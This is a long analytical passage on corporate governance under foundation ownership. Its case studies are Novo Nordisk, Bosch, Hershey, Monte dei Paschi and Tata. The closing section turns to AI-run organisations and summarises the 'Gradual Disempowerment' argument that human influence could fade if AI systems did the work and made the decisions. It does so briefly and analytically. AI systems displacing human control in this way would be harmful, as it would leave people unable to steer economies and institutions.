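Novo Nordisk launched Wegovy, an injection for weight loss, in 2021, and the drug made it the most valuable company in Europe. It then lost its lead to Eli Lilly. Gronholt-Pedersen (2025) blames supply shortages, commercial mistakes and cheap copies of the drug from American pharmacies. Markus Manns, a fund manager whose firm owns shares in Novo Nordisk, told Fick and Gronholt-Pedersen that the company had launched Wegovy without enough manufacturing capacity and had underestimated how many patients would pay for it themselves. By October 2025 the shares had fallen by two thirds from their 2024 peak. The Sun reported that the company had also cut its profit growth forecast three times that year.

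In May 2025 the foundation intervened, asking the company's board for more seats and a faster change of chief executive, according to its own account in *Lars Rebien Sørensen to join the board of directors of Novo Nordisk*. The company then announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would leave. On the same day, Lars Rebien Sørensen, the foundation's chair, joined the company's board as an observer. Sørensen was Jørgensen's predecessor as chief executive, from 2000 to 2016.

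Novo Nordisk named Mike Doustdar, one of its long-serving managers, chief executive in July. The company issued a profit warning the same day, and its shares fell by as much as 30 percent. In September he announced 9,000 job cuts, more than half of them in Denmark.

That was more than one job in nine. Novo Nordisk had about 41,000 employees in 2015 and 78,400 in August 2025. Fierce Pharma's *Novo Nordisk telegraphs board shake-up* reports that Sørensen later told investors the company had recruited huge numbers of people during the boom. By March 2026 it had 68,800 employees, according to Novo Nordisk (2026). Slides from PwC put the loss in Denmark at 4,572 positions, or 13 percent.

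In theory, one advantage of foundation ownership is that a company can credibly promise steady employment. Novo Nordisk broke any such promise when it made deep job cuts while still very profitable. It declared a dividend of DKK 11.70 a share for 2025, or about DKK 52 billion on all its shares, so a board that put its staff first would have had the money to delay the cuts. But a comfortable board that answered to nobody would probably not have let the chief executive go and cut so deeply.

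### The foundation's chair takes over the board

That summer the foundation and the company's board still described themselves as aligned. On 21 October 2025 the board's chair, Helge Lund, announced that he and six other directors would leave. Of the eight directors elected by shareholders, only Kasim Kutay, who runs the foundation's holding company, stayed. The four employee representatives also stayed.

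According to Novo Nordisk (2025), the board offered to add some new skills while keeping continuity, but the foundation wanted "a more extensive reconfiguration". The foundation had enough votes to decide the outcome, so the board called an extraordinary shareholders' meeting to elect its successors.

Sørensen gave the foundation's reasons on a call with investors, which BioSpace reported. He said the board had been too slow to see how much the American market was changing, and therefore too slow to make the managers respond. He described the dispute as being about how many directors to replace and how fast, and said he did not object to the strategy since Doustdar took over. BNN Bloomberg (2025) adds that the foundation thought the board was too cautious about changing managers, and wanted the company to focus more on selling directly to consumers.

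The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) proposed that Sørensen chair the company for two to three years. He would support the new management and find a chair who could lead the company into the 2030s. When an analyst called the change "a bit of a coup", Sørensen objected to the word, but he told investors that the foundation did not want to govern the company this way in future.

Novo Nordisk's group has had a rule against this kind of concentration. As Thomsen described it in 2016, a director may sit on the boards of no more than two of the foundation, its holding company and the operating company. Sørensen gave up the chair of the holding company, so he kept to the rule while chairing both the foundation and the operating company. Hansmann and Thomsen's index of managerial distance would hardly reflect the change, because a foundation can share two directors with its company without losing a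 point, and the index does not measure whether one of them chairs both boards.

The foundation also bears some responsibility for the mistakes it criticised. It had always held most of the votes and could have replaced directors at any annual meeting. Sørensen had chaired it since 2018, and Kutay was on the company's board while the company was supposedly too slow. The other directors lost their seats, but only Sørensen's colleagues on the foundation's board were in a position to judge his part in the affair.

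### The other shareholders object

Shareholders approved the new board on 14 November 2025, though the result was never in doubt. Lund told them that he and the foundation had failed to agree on "governance principles" as well as on board candidates, which suggests their disagreement was deeper than Sørensen had described.

The Danish Shareholders' Association wanted the foundation to stay at arm's length, and its head, Mikael Bak, asked for an independent chair within 18 months. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the third-largest shareholder, abstained without giving a reason, according to Reuters' *Norway's sovereign wealth fund to abstain from Novo Nordisk board vote* (2025). The California State Teachers' Retirement System planned to vote against, according to Bloomberg's *Norway wealth fund critical of Novo board shakeup* (2025). Their protest did not change the outcome. The Norwegian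 fund had 1.79 percent of the capital but only about 0.6 percent of the votes, because the foundation's A shares carry ten votes each.

Few of these investors defended the old board. Claus Henrik Johansen, who runs a Danish healthcare fund, said it did not deserve a good review, and Manns thought shareholders might tolerate weaker governance for a while. They objected mainly to how the foundation had used its power. Novo Nordisk's shareholders had bought their shares expecting the foundation to keep its policy of supporting an independent majority. Madsen (2025), in *Forsker*, reported in December that the researcher Martin Jes Iversen thought the foundation had harmed the Danish foundation model as a whole.

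Sørensen promised the meeting that he would look after all shareholders' interests. After the vote, only two of the five shareholder-elected directors were independent. The company had said it wanted an independent majority by the annual meeting in March 2026, and that meeting elected three more directors. If all three count as independent, five of the eight are. The March meeting also re-elected Sørensen as chair. His own timetable would let him stay until late 2028, well beyond the limit Bak had asked for.

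### A year later

Novo Nordisk has steadied since then, although it is hardly growing. In the third quarter of 2026, adjusted sales rose 6 percent and adjusted operating profit 34 percent from a year earlier, according to Morningstar's *Novo Nordisk Lifts Outlook as Rollout of Wegovy Weight-Loss Pill Continues* (2026). The company now expects both figures for the full year to be within 2 percent of their 2025 levels, after earlier warning that they might fall by as much as 6 percent. Net profit for the first nine months rose 14 percent to DKK 86.3 billion, according to Europa Press' *Novo gana un 14% más hasta septiembre y eleva previsiones anuales* (2026).

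The adjusted profit looks better than the reported one because it leaves out DKK 8.7 billion in write-downs, roughly half on one experimental drug and the rest on manufacturing. With these included, the quarter's operating profit was DKK 23.0 billion, down 9 percent at constant exchange rates, according to Novo. The quarter used for comparison was also weak, since the company announced its layoffs then and would have booked much of their cost.

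It is too early to credit the new board for the good news. Much of it comes from a pill version of Wegovy, which went on sale in the United States early in 2026 and brought in DKK 5.4 billion in the third quarter. Drugs take years to develop, so the managers and directors who left must have done most of the work on the pill, though the new team may deserve credit for selling it well. Meanwhile, Eli Lilly is still taking market share in injections, and patents on Wegovy's main ingredient expired in India, Canada and Brazil during 2026.

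### What investors would have done at Novo Nordisk

After a fall of that size, investor owners would probably have wanted a new chief executive too. One analyst told Fick and Gronholt-Pedersen that the foundation was behaving much like an activist investor, a shareholder who buys a stake to force changes. But an activist would have needed allies. If every share had carried one vote, the foundation's 28 percent of the capital would have left it about 22 points short of a guaranteed majority. With large investors abstaining or voting against it, it might have had to settle for a few board seats and an outside chair. Its extra votes let it respond faster and ignore the other shareholders.

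The lack of a takeover threat, a common worry about foundation ownership, matters less at Novo Nordisk because very few buyers could have bid for a company of its size, whoever owned the shares. The Norwegian fund's 1.79 percent stake was worth $5.54 billion in mid-2025, which implies a price of about $310 billion for the whole company.

The case does count against one prediction of agency theory. The Danish data on departing managers suggested that foundation boards act when a company makes a loss, but did not show what they do when a profitable company could do much better. In this case, the foundation removed the leaders of one of the most profitable large companies in the world because it had fallen behind a competitor.

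The foundation's conduct fits the first purpose in its charter, to provide a stable basis for the company's business. Replacing seven directors within a month was disruptive, but doing nothing while the company lost its main market would have been easier to criticise. The company's survival was never at stake. Among the insiders, Sørensen gained a great deal of influence but no obvious fortune. He has mentioned that he owns Novo Nordisk shares, so he has a personal interest in the recovery. That interest makes Novo Nordisk a less pure case of control without owners than its legal form suggests, although he shares it with the shareholders who objected to him.

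### From Novo Nordisk to Lundbeck

The changes at the top of the group mostly gave new roles to people who already had ties to it. Lars Green, the new chair of Novo Holdings, spent most of his career in the group and was in Novo Nordisk's executive management from 2017 to 2019 (Novo Holdings, 2025). Britt Meelby Jensen, the vice chair of Novo Holdings, joined the Novo Nordisk board in November 2025.

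Novo Nordisk's leaders are also moving to another foundation and the company it controls. *Tidligere Novo-direktør lander ny post* (Jæger, 2026) reported in October that Jørgensen, the former chief executive, would become chair of Lundbeck, a Danish company that makes drugs for brain diseases. He joined its board as an observer in November, and shareholders are due to elect him in 2027. Five weeks after the announcement about Jørgensen, the Lundbeck Foundation named Karsten Munk Knudsen, Novo Nordisk's departing finance chief, as its chief executive from 1 January 2027 (B.T., *Afgående Novo-direktør skal lede Lundbeckfonden*, 2026). The foundation owns 69 percent of Lundbeck (Cedar News, *Afgående Novo-direktør skal lede Lundbeckfonden*, 2026).

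Knudsen became finance chief in 2018, so he worked under Jørgensen for about seven years. He will now run the foundation that controls Lundbeck, which Jørgensen is to chair. The foundation's board has the final say, but it will depend on Knudsen for much of what it learns about Lundbeck. The two boards have different members, so the organisations may look well separated on a measure based on shared directors, even though Knudsen and Jørgensen are old colleagues.

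One innocent explanation for the appointments is that Denmark has few people who have helped to run a very large drug company. Both men also presided over years of extraordinary growth. Still, concern for their reputation is one of the main reasons to expect directors without a financial stake to work hard. Jørgensen lost his job after the foundation pressed for a change, and 17 months later another foundation-owned company offered him its chair. If that is typical, even serious setbacks do little harm to a reputation among Danish foundations, and directors may be lenient with one another. Two appointments are too few to show that it is typical.

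### What Bosch keeps and what it pays out

Bosch's charitable foundation needs the dividends but has no vote and, according to Bosch (2026), no influence on the group's strategy. The trust company that votes has almost no claim on the dividends. Fleishman's argument that foundations will insist on dividends to meet their expenses therefore does not apply to Bosch.

Bosch's dividends are small. In 2023 the company earned €2,640 million after tax and paid out €170 million, or 6 percent. In 2024 profit fell to €1,332 million and the dividend was €186 million, or 14 percent. These figures come from Bosch's annual report, *Geschäftsbericht 2024*. Over the two years the company kept 91 percent of its profit. The table adds the 2025 figures from Bosch (2026) and measures the dividend against operating profit.

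| € billion, except percentages | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 91.6 | 90.3 | 91.0 |
| Operating profit | 4.8 | 3.1 | about 1.8 |
| Operating profit as a share of sales | 5.3% | 3.5% | about 2% |
| Dividend | 0.170 | 0.186 | 0.289 |
| Dividend as a share of operating profit | 3.5% | 6.0% | about 16% |
| Research and development | 7.3 | 7.8 | 7.9 |
| Equity | 47.9 | 50.0 | 48.4 |
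| Equity ratio | 44% | 44% | 42% |

Bosch raised its dividend by more than half in 2025, the worst of the three years. A board that was starting to hoard money would have cut it. Equity also fell by €1.6 billion while research spending rose slightly, so Bosch let its reserves shrink in a bad year, as a company that holds them for emergencies should.

Even so, Bosch pays out little of its profit. If it had paid out 35 percent in 2023 and 2024, shareholders would have received €1.39 billion instead of €356 million. The difference of about €1 billion is 7 percent of what Bosch spent on research in those years, so an ordinary dividend would still have left enough money for research. Nearly all of the dividend would have gone to the foundation's work in health, education and international affairs.

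Bosch's after-tax profit was 5.5 percent of equity in 2023 and 2.7 percent in 2024. Those are poor returns, and investors could have earned more on the retained money elsewhere. But they are averages over the whole business in a slump, and the research Bosch is paying for now might bring in nothing until the 2030s. A few bad years cannot show that the money was wasted, but after several more like these, the case for retaining it would look weak.

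Robert Bosch made the company's future and his charitable work a joint mission, in the words of Bosch (2026). He did not specify how to divide the money between them, and the people who decide have no duty to spend any on charity. The low payout therefore serves the company's future but rather neglects his charitable work.

### Buying into heating and cooling

Bosch spends some of its retained profit on acquisitions. In 2015 it bought out its partners in two joint ventures, the appliance maker BSH and a maker of steering systems. In July 2024 it agreed to buy the home air-conditioning businesses of Johnson Controls and Hitachi for about €7.4 billion, its largest purchase, and completed the deal a year later. The price was about 40 times the 2024 dividend and more than five times that year's profit.

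Jensen warned about this sort of purchase. Bosch is a mature company with large reserves and a declining main business, and its managers bought into another industry. Shareholders in a listed company can usually spread their risk more cheaply by buying shares in an air-conditioning company. The Bosch foundation cannot do that, because nearly all its wealth is in one company and it has no vote on what the company does with its profit. Owning a business outside car parts is a reasonable precaution for a company told to survive.

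The early results are unimpressive. Operating profit in the division that took over the new business fell from about €400 million in 2024 to €41 million in 2025, or 0.5 percent of its sales. The 2025 figure includes only a few months of the new business and probably a good part of the cost of absorbing it. If Bosch were listed, its share price would have shown at once whether investors thought it had paid too much. Because Bosch is unlisted, the evidence will have to come from several years of accounts.

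### The job cuts

In late 2024 Bosch planned to cut up to 10,000 jobs. Frank Sell, a works council leader who also sits on the supervisory board, said the plans had created an "absolutely unbearable" atmosphere (Fortune, 2024). On 25 September 2025 Bosch announced another 13,000 job cuts by 2030 in its car-parts division, which had an annual shortfall of about €2.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Bosch to Shed 13,000 Jobs as Auto-Industry Slump Deepens* (2025). This second round amounts to about 3 percent of Bosch's worldwide workforce. Eurofound, an EU agency that tracks restructuring, counts 8,610 of those jobs at five German locations, including 3,500 in Feuerbach, a district of Stuttgart.

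Management called the cuts "unavoidable" in a statement quoted in *Bosch to cut 13,000 jobs in automotive division* (Mishra, 2025). It blamed a weak European car market and growing competition. Bosch also had too much capacity for electric drives, since drivers have been slower to switch than it expected. In 2025 it set aside €2.7 billion for restructuring (Bosch, *Key data for the 2025 business year*), about a third of its annual research spending.

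Employee representatives accepted little of this. Sell said that Bosch was "squandering trust" by cutting on this scale without guaranteeing the future of its German plants, according to Brussels Signal (2025). He argued that the company should instead spend the money the cuts would cost on new products, as Mexico Business News' *Bosch Plans 10% Workforce Cut in Germany by 2030* reported. A representative of IG Metall, the metalworkers' union, spoke of a "pitch-black day for social partnership", according to electrive's *Bosch to cut another 13,000 jobs in its mobility division* (2025). The same article reports that Bosch had promised its German staff job security until 2027. Until then it can cut jobs only through voluntary measures such as severance pay and early retirement.

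Sell's proposal is probably weaker than it sounds. Extra research does not create work for factories whose parts are in too little demand, and Bosch had already increased its research spending. His complaint about trust is stronger. German staff accepted the idea that Bosch was a different kind of employer, and the plan continues for three years after the promise of job security expires. But Bosch has so far kept its formal promise, at considerable cost.

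Bosch's competitors were also cutting jobs. Bloomberg's *Germany's Industry Crisis Deepens as Bosch Cuts 13,000 Workers* (2025) lists cuts at Continental, Schaeffler, ZF and Volkswagen, which have several kinds of owner. The Schaeffler family controls Schaeffler and is the largest shareholder in Continental, while a foundation administered by ZF's home city owns most of ZF. Employment at German car-parts suppliers had fallen by almost 12 percent in two years, so foundation control does not seem to have made Bosch's cuts much milder or harsher than those in the rest of the industry.

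### What investors would have done at Bosch

Investor owners would almost certainly have taken larger dividends. They would probably also have pressed for cuts sooner, and might have made Bosch sell or separate its car-parts division instead of buying into another industry. Continental, a listed company, split off its car-parts business in September 2025.

They might also have changed the management. Bosch aims for an operating margin of at least 7 percent, and the table shows how far it has moved from that target. Stefan Hartung, who has run the company since 2022, was still in charge in April 2026, when he and his finance chief presented the annual results in the speech *Developing forward* (Hartung and Forschner, 2026). Bosch expects a margin of 4 to 6 percent for 2026, which would still miss the target. When managers keep their jobs through years of poor results, that is one of the signs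 of drift. But the whole industry has had poor results, and replacing Hartung would not have revived European car sales.

In theory, a committed board under strain would spend its reserves to keep its promises and dismiss a chief executive who keeps failing. Bosch has done the first and Novo Nordisk the second. This might be because Novo Nordisk's foundation gets its grant money from the company and can see the company's share price every day, which gives it reasons to act quickly that Bosch's trust company lacks. The state of the two industries might also explain the difference, since one competitor had overtaken Novo Nordisk while nearly all of Bosch's competitors were struggling too.

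Bosch's conduct seems to have served the company's survival more than anyone's private interests. German employees got some protection, and managers were able to run a larger and more varied company than most shareholders would have allowed. The grant recipients have the best grounds for complaint.

### What two prominent cases cannot prove

The case of Novo Nordisk is enough to disprove the claims that foundations never remove the managers of a profitable company and that a foundation's policy of keeping its distance protects the other shareholders. But Novo Nordisk and Bosch are not evidence of how foundations usually behave, because they are famous for having grown very large, while foundation-owned companies that stagnated and closed get little attention.

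Nobody can know how Novo Nordisk or Bosch would have done under different owners. The closest comparison for Novo Nordisk is Eli Lilly, which overtook it after decades of doing worse in diabetes. Comparing the two can therefore favor either kind of ownership, depending on the years chosen. Outside forces also caused much of what happened to Novo Nordisk and Bosch, with American drug pricing and copycat pharmacies affecting Novo Nordisk and Chinese carmakers affecting Bosch.

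The events are also recent. Sørensen has said he intends to hand over to a successor in 2027 or 2028, but he may stay. The air-conditioning business may turn out to be a bargain. Until these outcomes are known, much of the public evidence about motives comes from statements by people with a position to defend.

Both companies also have checks that most foundation-owned companies lack. Novo Nordisk has a daily share price and large outside investors who complain in public. At Bosch, German law gives employees half the seats on the supervisory board, so someone like Sell hears of plans early and can comment on them to the press. At many Danish foundations, everyone on the board is also a director or executive of the company. If a small, unlisted company owned by such a foundation slowly declined, there might be nobody outside the boardroom with both the knowledge and the motive to object.

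## Cases where foundation control went wrong

Three well-known cases show how control by a foundation or trust can fail. The trust that controls Hershey, the American chocolate maker, tried to sell the company in 2002, and Pennsylvania's authorities blocked the sale to protect the company's home town. The foundation behind the Italian bank Monte dei Paschi di Siena borrowed to keep control of the bank and lost nearly all its wealth. The trustees of India's Tata Trusts are fighting one another and the head of the company they control.

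Thomsen argues that foundation ownership avoids the family conflicts in family firms and the political interference in state-owned ones, but says this depends on a climate of good governance. These cases suggest that good governance matters a lot. Statistical studies are unlikely to capture such failures. Schröder and Thomsen's international comparison excludes banks and foundations with government links, so it could not have included Monte dei Paschi, and companies that foundations have lost tend to drop out of samples. But these cases are famous because they went wrong, so they can't show how often foundations fail.

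### Hershey's abandoned sale

Milton Hershey built a chocolate company and the town of Hershey, Pennsylvania, and left his fortune to a trust for a boarding school for needy children. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) reports that the trust had about 30 percent of the company's shares and more than 75 percent of the votes. In 2005 the trust was worth $8.8 billion, over half of it in Hershey shares, and the school had about 1,700 pupils, so the trust held more than $5 million per child. The trust is exempt from the 1969 limit on business holdings, and Congress evidently created that exemption partly for Hershey.

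Because the trust had so much money in one company, a bad decade for the chocolate business could have hurt the school. In December 2001, the office of Mike Fisher, Pennsylvania's attorney general, which supervises the state's charities, reportedly urged the trustees to spread the risk. The trust's deed gave them full power over its investments and did not require them to keep the company.

On 25 July 2002 the Wall Street Journal reported that the trustees planned to sell. Residents started a "Derail the Sale" campaign. Fisher, who was running for governor, went to court to stop the sale, and a local judge temporarily blocked it. Wrigley, the chewing-gum maker, made the best bid, offering $12.5 billion, or about $89 a share, and promising to keep the local factories open. The trustees debated for ten hours and then rejected all the bids by ten votes to seven. Their chairman had received death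 threats and had an armed guard at his home.

| Date in 2002 | Event | Closing share price |
|---|---|---|
| 24 July | Last day before the news | $62.50 |
| 25 July | Newspaper reports the planned sale | $78.30 |
| 3 September | Court hearing | $75.60 |
| 4 September | Judge blocks the sale | $72.51 |
| 17 September | Trustees reject the bids, just before midnight | $73.81 |
| 18 September | First trading day afterwards | $65.00 |

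### How much value the trust gave up

Klick and Sitkoff calculated an abnormal return of 25.5 percent on the day the news broke and nearly −12 percent on the day after the trustees gave up, using the 100 trading days before the news as a baseline.

In a study of one company, an ordinary jump in the share price can look like the effect of an event. To test for this, Klick and Sitkoff calculated abnormal returns for 600 random days in the surrounding years, and for random days at six competitors. They measured each return in multiples of the share's usual daily variation. Hershey's return was 21.3 on this measure on the day of the news and 9.8 on the day after the cancellation, while none of the 556 observations for competitors exceeded 8.9. The effect of the judge's order is less certain, because Hershey's shares would move that much by chance on about 9 percent of days.

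Klick and Sitkoff conclude that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth, including $850 million of the trust's. These figures seem to be about a quarter too high. They took 25.5 percent of the company's value after the jump, $10.7 billion, but an abnormal return is a percentage of the price before it. The gain should be

25.5% × $10.7 billion × 62.50 / 78.30 ≈ $2.2 billion

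and the trust's part of it about $690 million.

That is still a lot of money, but not all of it reflects bad supervision. Klick and Sitkoff call the trust's part an agency cost, but acknowledge that the price may have risen because investors expected savings from a merger or a buyer who would overpay. Bids also raise the share prices of companies with other kinds of owner. Shares in Dow Jones, the family-controlled publisher of the Wall Street Journal, rose by more than half in a day when News Corporation bid for it in 2007. The Hershey figure is good evidence of what the trust gave up by not selling, but much weaker evidence that it let the managers run the company badly.

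Some separate evidence suggests that the Hershey company was too cautious. After the Second World War, Milton Hershey's successor rationed chocolate instead of building more capacity because he worried that swings in cocoa prices might hurt the trust. Klick and Sitkoff partly blame this decision for the company's weak position outside the United States.

### The town's claim on the company

Fisher argued in court that the public is the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust, so trustees may not run one in a way that harms the public. The judge expected a buyer to cut jobs to recover the price it had paid, and said the school, the company and the community had a "symbiotic relationship". He also noted that the trust's income had always exceeded the school's costs.

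The economic part of this argument has some merit. If a buyer planned to pay for the premium by closing factories, part of the shareholders' gain would have been the town's loss, and society would have gained less than the share price implied. The town also feared losing things that had no price. August Memmi, a local official, told the business magazine Florida Trend that residents would lose part of their identity along with the company.

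The legal argument is weaker, because the deed reserved the trust's income for the school and gave the town no claim. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust* accepts that a trustee could reasonably have voted for or against the sale, but calls the attorney general's and the courts' handling of the case outrageous. It adds that Hershey himself considered selling the company more than once.

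Protecting the town this way was also expensive. The trust's $690 million equals about $54,000 for each of the town's 12,771 residents, who received none of it. The company still announced layoffs in 2007.

All seven trustees who had voted to continue with the sale soon left the board, along with three who had opposed it. Four new members from central Pennsylvania joined. In November 2002, the state changed its law to require trustees in this position to consider a company's importance to its community and notify the attorney general before selling control. If the attorney general objects, the trustees must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the sale is necessary.

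In 2002, Hershey's trustees were willing to give up control, but the state made them keep it. Hershey had an outside check, but the man in charge of it wanted votes from people who depended on the company, and the children at the school could not vote.

### Pay and conduct at the Hershey trust

The same office did less about the trustees' own conduct. The trust reached settlements with the office in 2003, 2013 and 2016. Capital Research Center, a conservative research group, describes them as marginal reforms. The 2013 settlement followed an investigation into, among other things, the trust's purchase of a golf course and the pay of the trust's directors.

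Supervisors and trustees were sometimes close. In the 2012 election for attorney general, the Republican candidate promised to hand the Hershey case to an independent prosecutor because his father-in-law was LeRoy Zimmerman, a former attorney general who later chaired the trust's board. Fouad, in *Charity and Children Suffer as Hershey's Board Fends Off Lucrative Merger Bid*, argues that the trust serves Pennsylvania's politicians and their cronies better than it serves needy children. Fouad, a former pupil, campaigned against the trust's leaders for many years, so he is hardly neutral, but the family tie makes his complaint easier to believe.

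The school's slow growth is a more serious sign of drift. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Book on Hershey Trust Makes Clear Self-Regulation Doesn’t Work* (2015) puts the charity's wealth at $12 billion and the number of children at a couple of thousand. Its assets had therefore grown by over a third in ten years, to about $6 million for each child. Sitkoff told the Philadelphia Inquirer that a charity with far more money than its mission needs invites waste and mismanagement.

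Boards of investor-owned companies also refuse good offers and pay themselves too much, but a family that turns down a good bid loses its own money. The family that controlled Dow Jones was divided over selling, as Hershey's trustees were, but enough of its members accepted the offer for the sale to go through. Hershey's trustees had no personal financial reason to accept, and they faced death threats if they did.

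### How Monte dei Paschi's foundation lost its bank

Monte dei Paschi, founded in 1472, is often called the world's oldest bank. It became a company in 1995 under a new banking law, with a charitable foundation as its owner. Seven Pillars Institute's *Case Study* reports that the local council appointed half of the foundation's directors. It adds that a regional commission that investigated the bank's crisis listed political control of the foundation among the bank's main ties to Siena. Nonprofit Quarterly's *The Italian Foundation at the Heart of the Monte dei Paschi Bank* notes that the bank was the city's largest employer. Local politicians therefore had a strong interest in keeping it Sienese.

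Italian law later required such foundations to give up control of their banks by 2003. Menasci (2019) describes how the Siena foundation used legal tricks to comply formally while keeping control in practice. Siena benefited from this arrangement for some years, because the bank often paid dividends and much of the money went back into the local economy.

Euromoney's *How Italian banks built new foundations* reports that the bank had the highest costs relative to income of Italy's major banks. The foundation protected the bank from a hostile takeover, but some analysts thought the foundation would also resist any merger that diluted its own control.

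In late 2007, Monte dei Paschi agreed to buy a rival, Antonveneta, for about €9 billion. The bank needed new capital for the purchase and again when the financial crisis hit, and the foundation had to find money for new shares or lose control.

Italian law normally limited the debt of a foundation like Monte dei Paschi's to 20 percent of its net assets, but Fox Business' *Top Monte Paschi investor piled on debt under Treasury's eye* reports that the Treasury let this one borrow more. One source said it was hard to refuse, partly because the bank might otherwise have failed to raise the money. The Treasury was a poor guardian of the foundation's wealth because it was also worried about the bank.

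An example shows why the limit mattered. Suppose a foundation has 100, all in one bank's shares, and borrows another 20 to buy more. If the shares fall by 80 percent, its holding drops from 120 to 24, leaving 4 after it repays the loan. If it had obtained permission to borrow 30, its shares would be worth 26, less than it owed. Without any loan it would have 20, and if it had also kept half its money in safe assets, it would have 60.

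The foundation decided in February 2012 to give up control, but it was still the largest shareholder in January 2013. That month it emerged that the bank's managers had used secret contracts with Deutsche Bank and Nomura to hide losses of an estimated €500 million to €750 million, according to ANSA's *MPS on brink of govt takeover says chairman* (2013). In December 2013 the bank urgently wanted to raise capital, but the foundation, which then held 33.5 percent of the shares and was trying to sell some of them, tried to delay this until May. The foundation was putting its own survival ahead of the bank's, because the delay would have given it time to find buyers but increased the risk that the state would have to take over the bank.

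The Monte dei Paschi foundation's stake in its bank eventually fell from 51 percent to 1.49 percent. When the bank planned another capital increase, rumoured to be €5 billion, the foundation would have needed about €75 million to keep even that stake. FIRSTonline's *Mps addio della Fondazione Passera in campo* calls this sum unthinkable for the foundation to pay. The Italian state rescued the bank in 2017 and became its majority owner.

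Investor-owned banks made similar mistakes. Antonveneta had belonged to the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, which Royal Bank of Scotland and two partners bought in 2007, also at a very high price. The British state had to rescue Royal Bank of Scotland a year later. But most of its shareholders could spread their money over many companies, and none had to borrow to stay in control. The losses at Siena fell on a single foundation and the people who relied on its grants.

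The lack of owners did not in itself make Monte dei Paschi reckless. Norway's savings banks also had no owners, and they came through a banking crisis better than their competitors because they were cautious. Many of the Monte dei Paschi foundation's directors were appointed by outsiders who wanted something from the bank. Thomsen reports that earlier research found no difference in performance between foundations whose boards appointed themselves and those whose boards were appointed by outsiders, and that the self-appointed boards did slightly better if anything. Letting outsiders choose the board is therefore not a reliable safeguard unless they care about the foundation's purpose.

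### Tata's divided trustees

Charitable trusts own 66 percent of Tata Sons, the holding company of the Tata group. *Tata Trusts says board vote to keep Chandrasekaran in the saddle* (Kochuveedan, 2026) gives the group's value as $290 billion. The largest minority shareholder in Tata Sons is the Shapoorji Pallonji Group, which belongs to the Mistry family.

In October 2016 the board of Tata Sons suddenly removed its chairman, Cyrus Mistry. Ratan Tata, who chaired the Tata trusts and had run Tata Sons before Mistry, returned as interim chairman. Lars Rebien Sørensen later made a similar move from the foundation to the company at Novo Nordisk. Natarajan Chandrasekaran, who had led the Tata group's software company, became chairman of Tata Sons in 2017. Mistry accused the trusts of interfering in the business, and the two sides fought in court until India's Supreme Court upheld his removal in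 2021.

The trustees were fairly united while Ratan Tata was alive. He died in 2024, and his half-brother Noel Tata became chairman of the trusts. In 2025 several trustees refused to keep a colleague, Vijay Singh, on the Tata Sons board, and others then blocked the renewal of Mehli Mistry's term as a trustee.

The latest dispute is over Chandrasekaran's reappointment. On 17 September 2026 the board of Tata Sons voted four to one to give him another five years from February 2027, with Noel Tata voting against. Open Magazine's *Tata Sons Leadership Rift* (2026) reports that Chandrasekaran had earlier decided to step down that February. The trusts called the vote illegal and demanded a committee to choose his successor.

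The company's articles let the trusts nominate a third of the directors as long as they own at least 40 percent. Important decisions also need the support of a majority of these nominees. The trusts currently have two nominees, Noel Tata and Venu Srinivasan, so both must agree. Srinivasan voted for Chandrasekaran, and *No relief for Tata Trusts* (Joshi, 2026) reports that the acting chair broke the tie with a casting vote. The trusts argue that a casting vote cannot replace the missing consent, and cite the Supreme Court's ruling in the Mistry case.

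Two of the trusts sued in November for 650 million rupees in damages. According to The Hitavada's *Tata Trusts’ battle reaches HC doorstep* (2026), they also asked the Bombay High Court to stop Chandrasekaran from using a casting vote at the next board meeting. The court refused to intervene before the meeting, but made the meeting's decisions subject to the outcome of the case. The next hearing is in January 2027.

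At that meeting, on 30 November, Chandrasekaran used his casting vote to approve a plan to list Tata Sons on the stock exchange, according to The New Indian Express' *Tata Sons board approves listing plan; rejects Noel Tata's reorganisation proposal* (2026). India's central bank requires the listing. The board rejected Noel Tata's proposed reorganisation, which would have kept the company private. It also agreed to seek ways for the Shapoorji Pallonji Group to turn its shares into cash, according to Rediff's *Tata Sons board backs listing, rejects Noel Tata's restructuring plan* (2026).

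The trustees also disagree about their own organisation. Srinivasan has asked the Charity Commissioner to investigate. The New Indian Express' *Tata Sons boardroom feud spills into Tata Trusts* (2026) reports that he accuses one of the trusts of issuing a resolution the day before the September vote to keep him from taking part. He and Singh have also accused a third trustee, Darius Khambata, of influencing the choice of new trustees and trying to consolidate control, according to Free Press Journal's *Tata Trusts Rift Deepens*. These are one side's claims, and nobody has ruled on them yet.

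A shareholder with 66 percent could normally call a shareholders' meeting and replace the directors. The Tata trusts have trouble doing this because they disagree, and an order from the Charity Commissioner has held up their joint representation at the annual meeting. The trusts' representatives are so divided that the company's chairman can largely act without them. This differs from economists' usual worry about foundations, which is that nobody can remove the people who control them.

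The listing could help because it would give the company a share price and minority shareholders a way to sell their shares. Noel Tata may oppose it to protect the trusts' influence for the sake of their charitable work, or to protect his own influence. The public record does not show which, or why Chandrasekaran supports the listing.

Heirs to investor-owned companies have similar quarrels. After the founder of Reliance, another huge Indian group, died in 2002 without a will, his sons Mukesh and Anil Ambani fought over the group for years. As owners, they could end the dispute by dividing the companies between them, which they did in 2005. Tata's trustees cannot each take a share and leave, so unless they agree, courts and regulators will have to decide who speaks for the trusts.

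## Whether the evidence carries over to organisations run by AI

Foundation-owned companies show that control without owners does not always lead directors to come to serve themselves. They are weak evidence about how often it does, and weaker evidence about organisations run by AI. Most of the conditions that seem to keep foundation directors from serving themselves would change or disappear if AI systems took over their work, although AI controllers might also avoid some human failings. Lawyers compare two AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, with foundation-owned ones, but people control both, so neither shows what would happen under AI control.

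### What the fear is

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states now serve people fairly well mainly because they need people. Companies need workers, who are also their customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of national output, and pay for labour is about 60 percent. People also steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, but Kulveit and colleagues think these systems' need for people may matter more. If AI systems did the work and made the decisions, growth would no longer be tied to human welfare.

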